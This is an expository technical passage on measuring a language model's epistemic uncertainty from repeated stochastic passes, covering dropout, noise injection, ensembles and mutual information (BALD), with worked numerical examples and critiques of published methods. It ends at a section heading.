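# Measuring a language model's epistemic uncertainty from repeated stochastic passes: mutual information, conditional variance and top-1 flip rate

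## Uncertainty about the next token, and why a model is run many times

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and produces a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. When it spreads those probabilities widely, its prediction is uncertain. The text may allow many good continuations, or the model may lack the knowledge to single one out, and the probabilities alone are not enough to tell which. Researchers try to separate these cases by running the model many times on the same text, with some internal randomness switched on, and measuring how much its predictions change from run to run. Three measures of that change are mutual information, conditional variance and the top-1 flip rate, which is how often the most probable next token changes.

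### From a text to a distribution

Language models work on tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, describe the computation in two steps. A Transformer, the layered network at the core of most current language models, converts the text so far into a vector of numbers, the embedding. A linear layer then turns the embedding into one score per vocabulary entry, the token's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With x for the text so far, v for a token and z_v for its logit:

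p(v | x) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the network's weights so that these probabilities match the tokens that follow in the training data as closely as possible. After training, the weights stay fixed, and an ordinary model computes the same distribution each time it is given the same text, apart from small numerical effects. The only random step is when the software draws one token from the distribution, which it appends to the text before starting again.

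A good model should often spread its probability. After "the cat sat on the", as Zucchet and colleagues point out, "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable. The usual measure of this spread is entropy:

H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and ln k when k tokens share it equally. The exponential of the entropy therefore gives an effective number of candidate tokens. For example, three equally likely tokens have an entropy of about 1.10 nats, and exp(1.10) is about 3.

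Entropy reduces a whole distribution to one number, so very different distributions can have similar entropies. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, compare three distributions over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The first gives one token a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest over all the others. The second gives its top token 0.15 and divides 0.85 among a thousand others. The third is a tie at 0.5 between two tokens. Their entropies are 0.74, 6.29 and 0.69 nats, respectively. The near-certain prediction has slightly higher entropy than the tie because its remaining 0.05 is spread over so many tokens.

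### Two reasons for a flat distribution

A harder problem is that entropy, even when it describes the shape of the distribution well, doesn't distinguish a model that lacks a fact from a prompt that has many natural continuations. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain there is missing a fact. "Vänern is ___" has many natural continuations, so even a perfectly informed model would be uncertain. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Sweden" and "Norway" on the first prompt, and evenly between "a" and "the" on the second, the entropy is 0.69 nats both times.

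Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the text leaves several continuations open. *Kernel Token Contradiction*, a 2026 paper on checking the claims in model outputs, treats aleatoric uncertainty as desirable because it keeps a model creative, and links epistemic uncertainty to factual errors. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states that per-token entropy alone cannot separate the two.

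Ahdritz and colleagues used a second, larger model to isolate epistemic uncertainty. Where a small LLaMA model was uncertain about a token and a much larger one was almost certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. In Wikipedia articles, these tokens tended to be dates, people and technical vocabulary, as one would hope. But they acknowledge that the larger model also has gaps in its knowledge, and the strongest model available has no larger one to be compared with. Repeated passes are attractive partly because they don't require a second model.

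The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the set-up. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coin toss. Uncertainty about the outcome counts as chance until someone measures the coin's physical state, and then part of it counts as missing knowledge. They argue that doubt about what a user meant is also epistemic, because a clarifying question can reduce it. Repeated passes over a fixed text do not reduce this doubt. Only the model varies between passes, so the spread in its predictions can at most reflect doubt about the model.

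Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two-way split is overloaded, since researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty through densities, information and variances, which are different quantities. They advise treating a computed score as an estimate, possibly a poor one, of the reducible uncertainty. It is sensible to read mutual information, conditional variance and top-1 flip rate this way.

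A usable estimate of epistemic uncertainty would let a system withhold an answer, ask for clarification or defer to a person when that uncertainty is high. It would also help developers choose new training examples, which are most useful where more data can reduce the uncertainty.

### Sampling answers or sampling the model

"Running a model many times" can mean varying its output or varying its parameters. These are easy to confuse because both produce many results from one prompt. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts uncertainty methods by what they vary: nothing (a single pass), the output, the model's parameters, or the wording of the input.

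Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, the best-known output-sampling method, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They draw several answers from one model with fixed weights, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. In their example, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three separate strings and 0.33 nats when the two Paris answers are merged. Kuhn and colleagues say they use neither mutual information nor an ensemble (a set of separately trained models), citing the cost of training several large models.

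Sampling outputs adds no information about a single next token, because one pass already gives the exact probabilities that the samples would approximate. Sampling is useful for whole answers, which are too numerous to list, but every sample still comes from the same fixed distribution. *Semantic Energy* (2025) shows that, as a result, semantic entropy rates a wrong answer as reliable when the model repeats it consistently. On some datasets, nearly half of the cases in which all sampled answers agreed were wrong.

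*Semantic Energy* goes too far in concluding that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty. A model that lacks a fact may well spread its answers over several guesses, and on trivia questions with one right answer, that spread is a sign of ignorance. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted accuracy on such questions better than the baselines they tried. But a single distribution mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and drawing more samples from it does not separate them.

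Model sampling changes the distribution itself. Its usual justification is Bayesian. Let θ stand for the model's weights and D for the training data. A prior p(θ) describes which weights are plausible before training, the likelihood p(D | θ) measures how well given weights account for the data, and Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, a probability distribution over weights given the data:

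p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

A wide posterior means that many settings of the weights remain compatible with the data, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes as a sign of too few training examples. If those settings give different predictions for the next token, the data are not enough to determine the prediction. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network, so Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, draw M models from an approximation to it and average their predictions.

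Other methods leave the weights alone and inject noise into the network's intermediate computations. Either way, one run on a fixed text is a stochastic pass, and pass m yields its own next-token probabilities, the pass distribution p^(m). The average over all M passes is the mean prediction:

p̄(v) = (1/M) Σ_m p^(m)(v)

Suppose each of the two Vänern prompts is run twice (M = 2). On "Vänern is ___", both passes give "a" and "the" a probability of 0.5 each. On "Vänern is the largest lake in ___", one pass gives "Sweden" 0.9 and "Norway" 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. The mean prediction is an even split on both prompts, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the average alone doesn't show that the passes agree exactly on the first prompt and disagree sharply on the second.

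KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) puts a number on that kind of disagreement. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence of each pass from the mean prediction is 0.37 nats on the long prompt and zero on the short prompt. If the mean prediction is put first instead, the value for the long prompt becomes 0.51 nats. Because the order changes the result, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and a reported value is hard to interpret unless the order is given.

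A model with fixed weights and no internal noise produces the same next-token distribution on every pass. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) included such a deterministic model as a baseline. Its mutual information was about zero, and its conditional variance and flip rate were exactly zero. It still predicted poorly, with an average loss of 5.67 nats per token, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of roughly 1 in 290. The passes agreed because there was no noise, so their agreement is not evidence of what the model had learned. Noisy passes can mislead in a similar way if they all share the same gap in knowledge.

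### Scoring every pass on the same text

Passes are harder to compare over more than one token because their texts can diverge. Suppose two passes continue "The largest lake in Sweden is", one with "Vänern" and the other with "called". From the next token on, their inputs differ, so any difference between their predictions reflects both the internal randomness and the changed wording.

Teacher forcing avoids this. In every pass, the model reads the same given text and predicts each token from the tokens before it, regardless of what it would have written itself. The name comes from training, where a model learns to predict each word from the true preceding words instead of its own earlier predictions. The textbook *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. For a text of T tokens, M passes then yield M comparable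 distributions at each of the T positions.

The given text can come from several sources. Ruffenach used prompts paired with stories. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, used the same arrangement for a different purpose, comparing compressed copies of a model with the original. The original model generated most of her texts by always choosing the most probable token. She also used real Wikipedia passages, partly because models without instruction training fall into loops when they generate text this way. In Zhang, Shi and colleagues' *TokUR* (2025), the unperturbed model writes an answer to a mathematics problem, and copies with slightly perturbed weights then score that answer token by token.

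Working token by token also keeps the calculation feasible. As Malinin and Gales note, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, and a model would need a separate run for each one. But working this way requires a choice about how to average across passes. Suppose one pass gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging at each position and then multiplying gives the pair a probability of 0.25. Multiplying within each pass and then averaging gives 0.41, because a pass that favours one of the tokens also favours the other. Averaging at each position discards that link. *TokUR* averages this way and states the assumption behind it, that each token gets a fresh draw of weights.

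In ordinary use, a model continues from its own output, including its mistakes, but under teacher forcing it continues from the given text even where it would have gone wrong. Scores on human-written text therefore describe the model's uncertainty when continuing text it might never have written. Scoring the model's own answer, as Zhang and colleagues do, is closer to how people use the model, but every prediction after an early error is then conditioned on that error.

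## Ways to make repeated passes differ

Repeated passes over the same text are informative only if something inside the model varies. Developers can switch off random parts of the network, add noise to its activations or weights, or train several versions of it. These options require very different amounts of compute, and they differ in how far they justify treating the passes as samples from the posterior over the model's weights.

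### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software sets a random selection of the network's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) to zero, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. With a dropout rate of p, the activation h_i becomes

h̃_i = z_i h_i / (1 − p)

where z_i is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average value the same. The full set of z values is called a mask.

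Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, when it is normally switched off, so each pass draws new masks and produces its own next-token distribution. M passes take about M times the computation of one, but the method needs only one set of weights and no extra training.

In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani gave this procedure a Bayesian justification. Zeroing an activation has the same effect as zeroing all the weights that read from it, so drawing a mask amounts to drawing a set of weights θ from some distribution q(θ). Variational inference is a standard way to bring such a distribution close to the posterior. It maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the training data D:

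ln p(D) ≥ E_q[ln p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The gap between the two sides equals the KL divergence of q from the posterior, so raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior. The expectation on the right is high when the network predicts the data well under random masks. Dropout training already raises this expectation, because it fits the data under a fresh random mask at each step. The KL term keeps q near the prior, and Gal and Ghahramani showed that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, approximates this term. By this argument, training a network with dropout and weight decay already fits an approximate posterior, and each pass with dropout on uses weights sampled from it.

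The approximation can be poor because masks can only keep or remove groups of weights, and even the best distribution of that form may be far from the posterior. The argument also assumes that dropout was on during training.

### Models trained without dropout

Many current language models do not meet that condition because they were trained without dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes how dropout rates fell from 0.5 in the original 2012 work to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The developers of LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, report no dropout. Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, which is a minor problem when a model sees each training text only once.

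Liu, Bauer and Manning also tested whether models do better without dropout. They trained a BERT model and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted held-out text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it at all. Developers therefore have a good reason to leave dropout out, and they are unlikely to add it just because someone may later want to estimate the model's uncertainty.

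The central step of the variational argument fails for models trained without dropout. Their training did not optimize predictions under random masks, so it did not fit the variational distribution q. Turning dropout on afterwards still makes the passes differ, but the differences show how the network responds to a perturbation that was absent from its training.

It can even be unclear whether a model has dropout to switch on. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) states that the LLaMA models have no dropout layers, while *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (Liu, Benjamin and Zador, 2025) states that they have dropout only in the attention layers. Both descriptions are reasonable because the widely used Hugging Face software has an attention-dropout setting for LLaMA that is zero by default.

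### Switching dropout on anyway

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, measured how dropout affects accuracy in 19 models. The models were small, with at most about 355 million parameters, and most belonged to the BERT and GPT-2 families, which were trained with dropout. The results therefore don't show how dropout affects models trained without it, which one might expect to lose more accuracy.

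Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned each model to judge whether a proposed answer or continuation was correct, then ran it 100 times on 200 test items, half factual and half about common sense. At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models did worse than with dropout off. The score of a RoBERTa model that its developers had specialised for question answering fell from 0.735 to 0.497, about the 0.5 expected from guessing.

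This was the largest drop, and the typical effect was much smaller. Mean accuracy across all 19 models fell from about 0.656 to 0.642, and ten out of 19 is close to what chance would produce if dropout made no difference. Caiado and Hahsler also scored each pass separately and averaged the scores, whereas Monte Carlo dropout normally takes its answer from the mean prediction. Averaging the predictions first tends to cancel some errors, so their figures may overstate the loss.

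They conclude that dropout harms memory much more than reasoning. When they raised the dropout rate to 0.6 throughout the network, factual accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.533, while common-sense accuracy stayed near 0.5. But common-sense accuracy was only 0.508 with dropout off, so the models were already guessing and dropout could hardly lower it.

Two of the results suggest that dropout was not always switched on or off as intended. GPT-Neo-125M's accuracy did not vary over 100 passes when dropout was supposed to be on. Caiado and Hahsler interpret this as stability, but dropout may never have been active in that model. An ALBERT model's accuracy varied between passes, with a standard deviation of 0.013, when dropout was supposed to be off. Before using the method, it is worth checking that passes are identical with dropout off and different with it on.

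Dropout can still be useful for measuring uncertainty when it lowers accuracy, because a system can take its answer from a pass without dropout and use the dropout passes only to measure the spread. But if the dropout passes are no better than guesses, their spread is a poor measure of the uncertainty of the model that gave the answer.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues compared dropout with additive noise on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. The model answered 70.11% of the questions correctly without noise, 70.83% with small random numbers added to its activations, and 67.50% with 1% of the outputs of its upper feed-forward layers dropped. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout is more destructive because it removes information completely, while additive noise only blurs it.

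That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. On the 1,221 questions, the model gave about 32 fewer correct answers with dropout and about nine more with additive noise, a gain well within sampling error. The comparison also doesn't match the two disturbances in strength, so dropout may have done worse only because it disturbed the network more. The safer conclusion is that even a 1% dropout rate can reduce accuracy in a model trained without dropout.

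*Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) nevertheless uses dropout. Its method is for distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher", and it skips a training update when the teacher's passes disagree unusually strongly and the student's do not. To produce the passes, the software turns on all dropout layers and sets attention dropout to 0.1, whatever the model's normal setting, then restores the original configuration.

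Sengupta and colleagues checked that this made the passes differ. They ran two teachers, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, three times on each of 500 texts and computed mutual information, the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes' predictions. Mutual information was above zero for every text and averaged 0.049 for GPT2-XL and 0.152 for OPT-2.7B. The probability of the top token also varied, by an average of 0.074 for GPT2-XL and 0.079 for OPT-2.7B.

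This confirms that the noise was active, but not that the disagreement tracks the teachers' epistemic uncertainty, since almost any noise would give values above zero. Both teachers in the check come from families trained with dropout, so it doesn't show how the method behaves on the study's newer teachers, such as OpenLLaMA and Qwen2.

Running three extra passes per batch made training take 42% longer on instruction-following data, and between 106% and 170% longer on chat, mathematics and code.

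### Adding noise to activations or weights

There is no particular reason to disturb a model with dropout if it wasn't trained with dropout. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues instead draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and a maximum α, and add it to the feed-forward activations in roughly the top third of the layers. They use the same vector in all of those layers, because separate draws would partly cancel as the layers' outputs add up. They also keep it for the whole answer, so that each answer comes from a single altered model.

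The method needs no training and adds little computation. One batch can hold several copies of the prompt, each with its own noise, and all the copies share one set of weights. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues report no noticeable delay from the noise itself, although generating ten answers still takes more computation than generating one.

Their case for calling this Bayesian is that adding a number to an activation is roughly the same as changing the layer's bias, a constant that forms part of its weights. Each noise vector thus corresponds to a slightly different model. They also argue that changing the biases is equivalent to changing the other weights. For one output of a layer with inputs h_j, weights θ_j and bias γ, adding the same noise ε to every weight gives

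Σ_j (θ_j + ε) h_j + γ = Σ_j θ_j h_j + (γ + ε Σ_j h_j)

so the noise acts like a change of ε Σ_j h_j in the bias. But this works only if every weight moves by the same amount and the sum of the inputs is similar from text to text. Independent changes to the weights would affect different inputs differently, and a constant shift in the bias cannot reproduce that.

TokUR, the method with which Zhang and colleagues score mathematical reasoning, changes the weights directly. Giving every weight its own noise would take a lot of random numbers: a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries. TokUR confines the noise to a few directions. It first factorises the weight matrix W₀ by singular value decomposition, which finds the output directions in which the matrix has the strongest effect. It then keeps the r′ strongest directions as the columns of a matrix U′ and computes

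W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

where the entries of ε are independent normal random numbers with standard deviation σ. With the default of r′ = 8, the example matrix needs only 32,768 random numbers. Zhang and colleagues apply the noise to the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, with σ = 0.1 and two samples per estimate. The answer itself comes from the unperturbed weights, so the noise cannot make it worse.

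TokUR's noise formula gives little support for the paper's description of the noisy weights as an approximate posterior. For an input vector h, the noise in the layer's output is U′εᵀh, and its size depends only on σ and the length of h. Two input vectors of equal length therefore receive equally strong noise, even if one resembles millions of training examples and the other resembles none. A true posterior would be narrow in the directions that the training data constrained and wide elsewhere. TokUR can still give higher uncertainty on unfamiliar text if the rest of the network is more sensitive to the noise there, but that sensitivity may not match the network's lack of knowledge.

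Random mixing of late layers takes even less compute. Each Transformer layer updates a running vector, and normally only the last version goes to the output layer. With random mixing, each pass sends the output layer a randomly weighted average of the last few versions, so a prediction that is still changing in the final layers will vary more between passes. Only the mixing and the output layer need repeating, so the rest of the network can run once. Because the network's weights never vary, there is no basis for treating the samples as draws from a posterior over the weights.

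### Training several versions of the model

Training can also produce the variation. The most direct approach is to train several models separately, each from different random starting weights and usually with the data in a different order. Each pass then uses a different member of this ensemble, so there is no noise level to choose. The members agree where the training data lead them all to the same prediction, and they can disagree elsewhere.

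An ensemble requires a full training run and a full set of weights for every member, which is impractical for most users of large models. The members are also not exact posterior samples, because each run searches for one good set of weights and nothing ensures that the runs find different sets in proportion to their posterior probability. But their disagreement comes from fitting the data, so it is a more plausible measure of missing knowledge than disagreement produced by adding noise after training.

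Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes ensembles much cheaper. It is a way of fine-tuning a model without changing its original weights W₀. For an input h, the adapted layer computes

W₀h + BAh

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Only A and B change during fine-tuning. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, they have 65,536 entries together, about 0.4% of the original number. A LoRA ensemble consists of several such pairs, or adapters, trained from different random starts on top of one shared model. It requires several fine-tuning runs but only one copy of the large model.

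Disagreement among the members of a LoRA ensemble can show which predictions the fine-tuning data don't determine. It reveals much less about gaps left by the original training, because the members all share the pretrained weights and are therefore less diverse.

Bayesian versions of LoRA replace the separate adapters with a distribution. In BLoB, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, each entry of A has its own normal distribution while B stays fixed, and fine-tuning learns both the means and the standard deviations. Any number of samples can then be drawn after one training run. The related method TFB skips this training and searches for the largest suitable variance, using the same noise level throughout. BLoB's distribution is easier to justify as a posterior than TFB's because the data help determine how uncertain each entry is, but it covers only the adapter.

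It is also possible to build the randomness into the network before training, as Ruffenach does with variational neurons.

### The size of the noise is a setting

Any method that adds noise to a trained model requires choosing how much to add. Liu, Benjamin and Zador measured mutual information at several dropout rates and found that it rose steadily with the rate in each of their models. They take this as a sign that mutual information behaves as epistemic uncertainty should, but changing the rate did not change what the models had learned. The rise shows that mutual information responds to noise, so a value cannot be interpreted without knowing the noise level.

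A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and that noise moves the margin, the gap between their log-probabilities, up by s in half the passes and down by s in the others:

| Shift in the margin, s | Top token's probability in each pass | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.074 |

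Mutual information almost quadruples each time the noise doubles. If a user set an alarm at 0.05 nats, the same model and text would trigger it only at the highest of the three noise settings.

The same setting can also add different amounts of noise to different models. Liu, Benjamin and Zador point out that Phi-3.5-mini has three kinds of dropout module and LLaMA has one, so a rate of 0.1 disturbs Phi in more places. OPT-2.7B's higher average in the check by Sengupta and colleagues is therefore not evidence that it knows less than GPT2-XL. Their distillation method largely avoids this problem by comparing each model's score with its own earlier scores.

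In practice, researchers choose the noise level that works best. Zhang and colleagues found that very weak noise made their epistemic score no more useful than the model's ordinary log-probabilities, while strong noise distorted the predictions. Uncertainty scores rose sharply above a σ of about 0.2, and they interpret this as a sign that the weights had moved too far from their trained values. Their default of 0.1 is between these extremes.

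Liu, Pourreza and colleagues tried six values of α on validation questions and kept the best one for each combination of model and question set. For Mistral-7B, they chose 0.03 for school mathematics, 0.07 for common-sense questions and 0.01 for trivia. This is a sensible way to tune an error detector, but it is hard to reconcile with sampling from a posterior, because a model has one posterior given its training data, and the width of that posterior cannot change sevenfold with the questions a user asks.

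A single noise setting per model, scaled to the size of its activations, was slightly less effective at detecting errors in tests, but it makes noise levels easier to compare. A reported score should at least come with the type of noise, its strength and the layers it affects.

### Noise that should shrink as data grow

More data reduce epistemic uncertainty, so a good measure of it should fall as the training set grows. Ian Osband argued in 2016 that the uncertainty measured using dropout with a fixed rate need not fall, and a model with a single weight is enough to show why.

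Suppose a model with a single weight has to predict a quantity from noisy measurements that average 10 and have a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for the true value has a standard deviation of 1/√n after n measurements, which is 0.1 for 100 measurements and 0.01 for 10,000. If we train the weight using squared error and dropout at a rate of 0.1, the model will at best predict 10 when the mask keeps the weight and 0 when the mask removes it. The standard deviation across passes is then 3, however many measurements there are.

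Large networks have more capacity to adapt to dropout. Training with dropout can lead them to store information redundantly, so that their predictions on familiar text hardly depend on the mask. Developers can also learn the dropout rate from the data, which allows the noise to shrink. A fixed rate guarantees neither redundancy nor a reduction in noise, and training without dropout does not encourage such redundancy.

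Liu, Pourreza and colleagues defend their method on the same principle. They argue that posteriors narrow as data accumulate and that language models have enormous training sets, so a narrow band of noise around the trained weights is a reasonable substitute for the posterior. This argument supports using little noise, but it doesn't determine how little, or which weights should vary more than others. If the developers doubled the training data, α would stay the same until someone retuned it.

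| Source of variation | What sets its size | Response to more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout at a fixed rate | Chosen rate | Masks stay as random; predictions may or may not become steadier |
| Noise in activations or weights | Strength tuned on validation questions | Noise stays the same until someone retunes it |
| Random mixing of late layers | Chosen mixing weights | Mixing stays as random |
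| Bayesian LoRA with learned widths | Fine-tuning data and prior | Can narrow as fine-tuning data grow |
| LoRA ensemble | Differences between fine-tuning runs | Tends to narrow as fine-tuning data grow |
| Independently trained models | Differences between full training runs | Tends to narrow as training data grow |

Most work on large models uses added noise because the methods that respond to data require training. Scores from added noise can still be useful for ranking texts. If two texts go through the same model with the same noise, the model is more easily disturbed on the one with the larger spread. Only an experiment can show whether the model also makes more mistakes on such texts.

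## Mutual information across passes

Mutual information (MI) is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes. The first term reflects both the spread within each pass and the disagreement between passes, while the second reflects only the spread within each pass, so MI measures the disagreement.

### Computing it from M passes

For one position in a text, the computation has five steps:

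1. Run M stochastic passes and apply the softmax to each pass's logits, which gives the pass distributions p^(1), …, p^(M).
2. Average these distributions token by token to get the mean prediction p̄.
3. Compute the entropy of the mean prediction, H(p̄).
4. Compute the entropy of each pass distribution, H(p^(m)), and average the M results.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 3.

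As a formula:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p^(m))

Malinin and Gales call the first term total uncertainty and the second expected data uncertainty, their name for the aleatoric part. They use the difference to estimate knowledge uncertainty, their name for the epistemic part. The software only needs running totals of the probabilities and the entropies, so memory use does not grow with M. A small M saves computation but gives values that are too low on average.

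Three examples show how MI behaves. In each, the context has only two possible next tokens, and half the passes give one of the listed distributions while the other half give the other.

| Context | Pass distributions | Entropy of the mean (nats) | Mean of the entropies (nats) | MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51/0.49 and 0.49/0.51 | 0.6931 | 0.6929 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.95/0.05 and 0.55/0.45 | 0.562 | 0.443 | 0.119 |
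| C | 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The mean prediction in context A is an even split, which has the highest entropy possible with two tokens. But each pass also gives the two tokens about equal probability, so the passes barely disagree and MI is almost zero. Context C has exactly the same mean prediction but a much higher MI, because each pass gives a fairly high probability to a different token. The numbers for context C come from the prompt about Vänern, where one pass gave "Sweden" the higher probability and the other gave it to "Norway".

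In context B, one pass is nearly certain and the other is close to undecided. B's mean prediction has the lowest entropy of the three contexts, but its MI is about 600 times that of A. A system that flagged high entropy would treat A and C alike and rate B the safest. MI is highest in C, followed by B and then A.

An easy mistake in step 2 is to average the logits instead of the probabilities. In context B, this would raise the first token's probability from 0.75 to 0.83 and shrink the difference between the two entropies from 0.119 to 0.015 nats.

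### Disagreement with the mean prediction

MI is also the average KL divergence from each pass to the mean prediction. Writing out that average shows why:

(1/M) Σ_m KL(p^(m) ‖ p̄)

= (1/M) Σ_m Σ_v p^(m)(v) ln p^(m)(v) − Σ_v [(1/M) Σ_m p^(m)(v)] ln p̄(v)

= −(1/M) Σ_m H(p^(m)) + H(p̄)

The expression in square brackets is p̄(v), so the second sum is the entropy of the mean. In context B, the two distributions diverge from the mean by 0.144 and 0.094 nats, and the average is again 0.119. This average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the M distributions.

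MI is never negative, because a KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when all passes give exactly the same distribution. It cannot exceed the entropy of the mean prediction, because step 5 subtracts a term that is never negative. It also cannot exceed ln M. The mean prediction gives each token at least 1/M of the probability that any single pass gives it, so no pass can have a KL divergence from the mean greater than ln M. With two passes, the maximum is 0.693 nats, regardless of vocabulary size.

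MI equals the entropy of the mean prediction, H(p̄), when each pass puts all its probability on one token. Sengupta and colleagues use this case to justify a shortcut in their distillation method, assuming that language models are so overconfident that each pass has almost no entropy and MI nearly equals H(p̄). If one ordinary pass also approximates the mean prediction, its entropy can replace MI with much less computation.

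These two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If each pass puts nearly all its probability on one token but the token differs between passes, their mean is spread out, and an ordinary pass could resemble that mean only if its distribution were much more spread out than the others. The shortcut also fails in context A, where a single pass has nearly maximum entropy and MI is close to zero. Sengupta and colleagues do compute MI itself when they decide which training updates to skip.

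Passes can also be compared with one another instead of with the mean. Malinin and Gales average the KL divergence over all pairs of passes, and show that the result is MI plus the average divergence in the reverse direction, from the mean to each pass:

average pairwise KL = MI + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p̄ ‖ p^(m))

In context C, the pairwise average is the sum of MI (0.368) and reverse mutual information (0.511), or 0.879 nats. Reverse mutual information is never negative, so the pairwise average is never smaller than MI. It rises much more than MI when one pass almost rules out a token that others favour. If each of the two passes in context C gave its preferred token a probability of 0.999999, MI would be 0.693 nats and reverse mutual information 6.2 nats. However, only MI lets us split the entropy of the mean prediction into the spread within passes and the disagreement between them.

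### What the next token would reveal about the model

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two quantities are the next token and the version of the model that produced it.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two passes in context C, draws a token from its distribution, and shows an observer only the token. The observer's initial uncertainty about which pass was chosen is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the token is the first one, Bayes' rule makes the first pass 90% likely, which leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty. If it is the second, the second pass is 90% likely and the remaining uncertainty is the same. The MI is the expected reduction in uncertainty, 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

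In context A, a token reveals almost nothing about which pass produced it, because it moves the odds only from 50:50 to 51:49. In context B, the first token has a probability of 0.75 and reduces the uncertainty by only 0.036 nats, because it is likely under both passes. The second has a probability of 0.25 and reduces it by 0.368 nats, because it almost certainly came from the less confident pass. The average reduction, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.119 nats.

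If the passes sample weights from a posterior, the mutual information is information about which weights are right. If the passes differ through dropout or added noise, it is information about which activations were dropped or which random numbers were drawn.

The measure comes from active learning, in which a model helps to choose the examples that people label next. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to find the input x whose label y would reduce the uncertainty about the parameters θ the most. With D for the data so far, the expected reduction is

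H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, x, D]

The second term is the average entropy of the posterior after observing the label. This expression is very hard to compute directly because the parameter space usually has too many dimensions for reliable entropy estimates, and each pair of candidate input and possible label requires its own posterior update. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, comparing 1,000 texts could take 50 million updates.

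Mutual information is symmetric, though: the label reveals as much about the parameters as the parameters reveal about the label. Houlsby and colleagues could therefore rewrite the objective as

H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

This version needs only predictions and one posterior. Replacing the average over θ with an average over M passes gives the formula for MI. The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it selects inputs for which different parameter settings give confident but contradictory predictions. Many papers on language models call MI the BALD score.

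An older method, maximum entropy sampling, uses only the first term. Omitting the second term is harmless if the labels are equally random for every input, because that term is then constant. In classification they usually aren't, and Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which maximum entropy sampling repeatedly requests labels near the boundary between classes or where labels are mostly random. It would rank context A first, although a label there would teach the model next to nothing.

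### From token scores to a score for a whole answer

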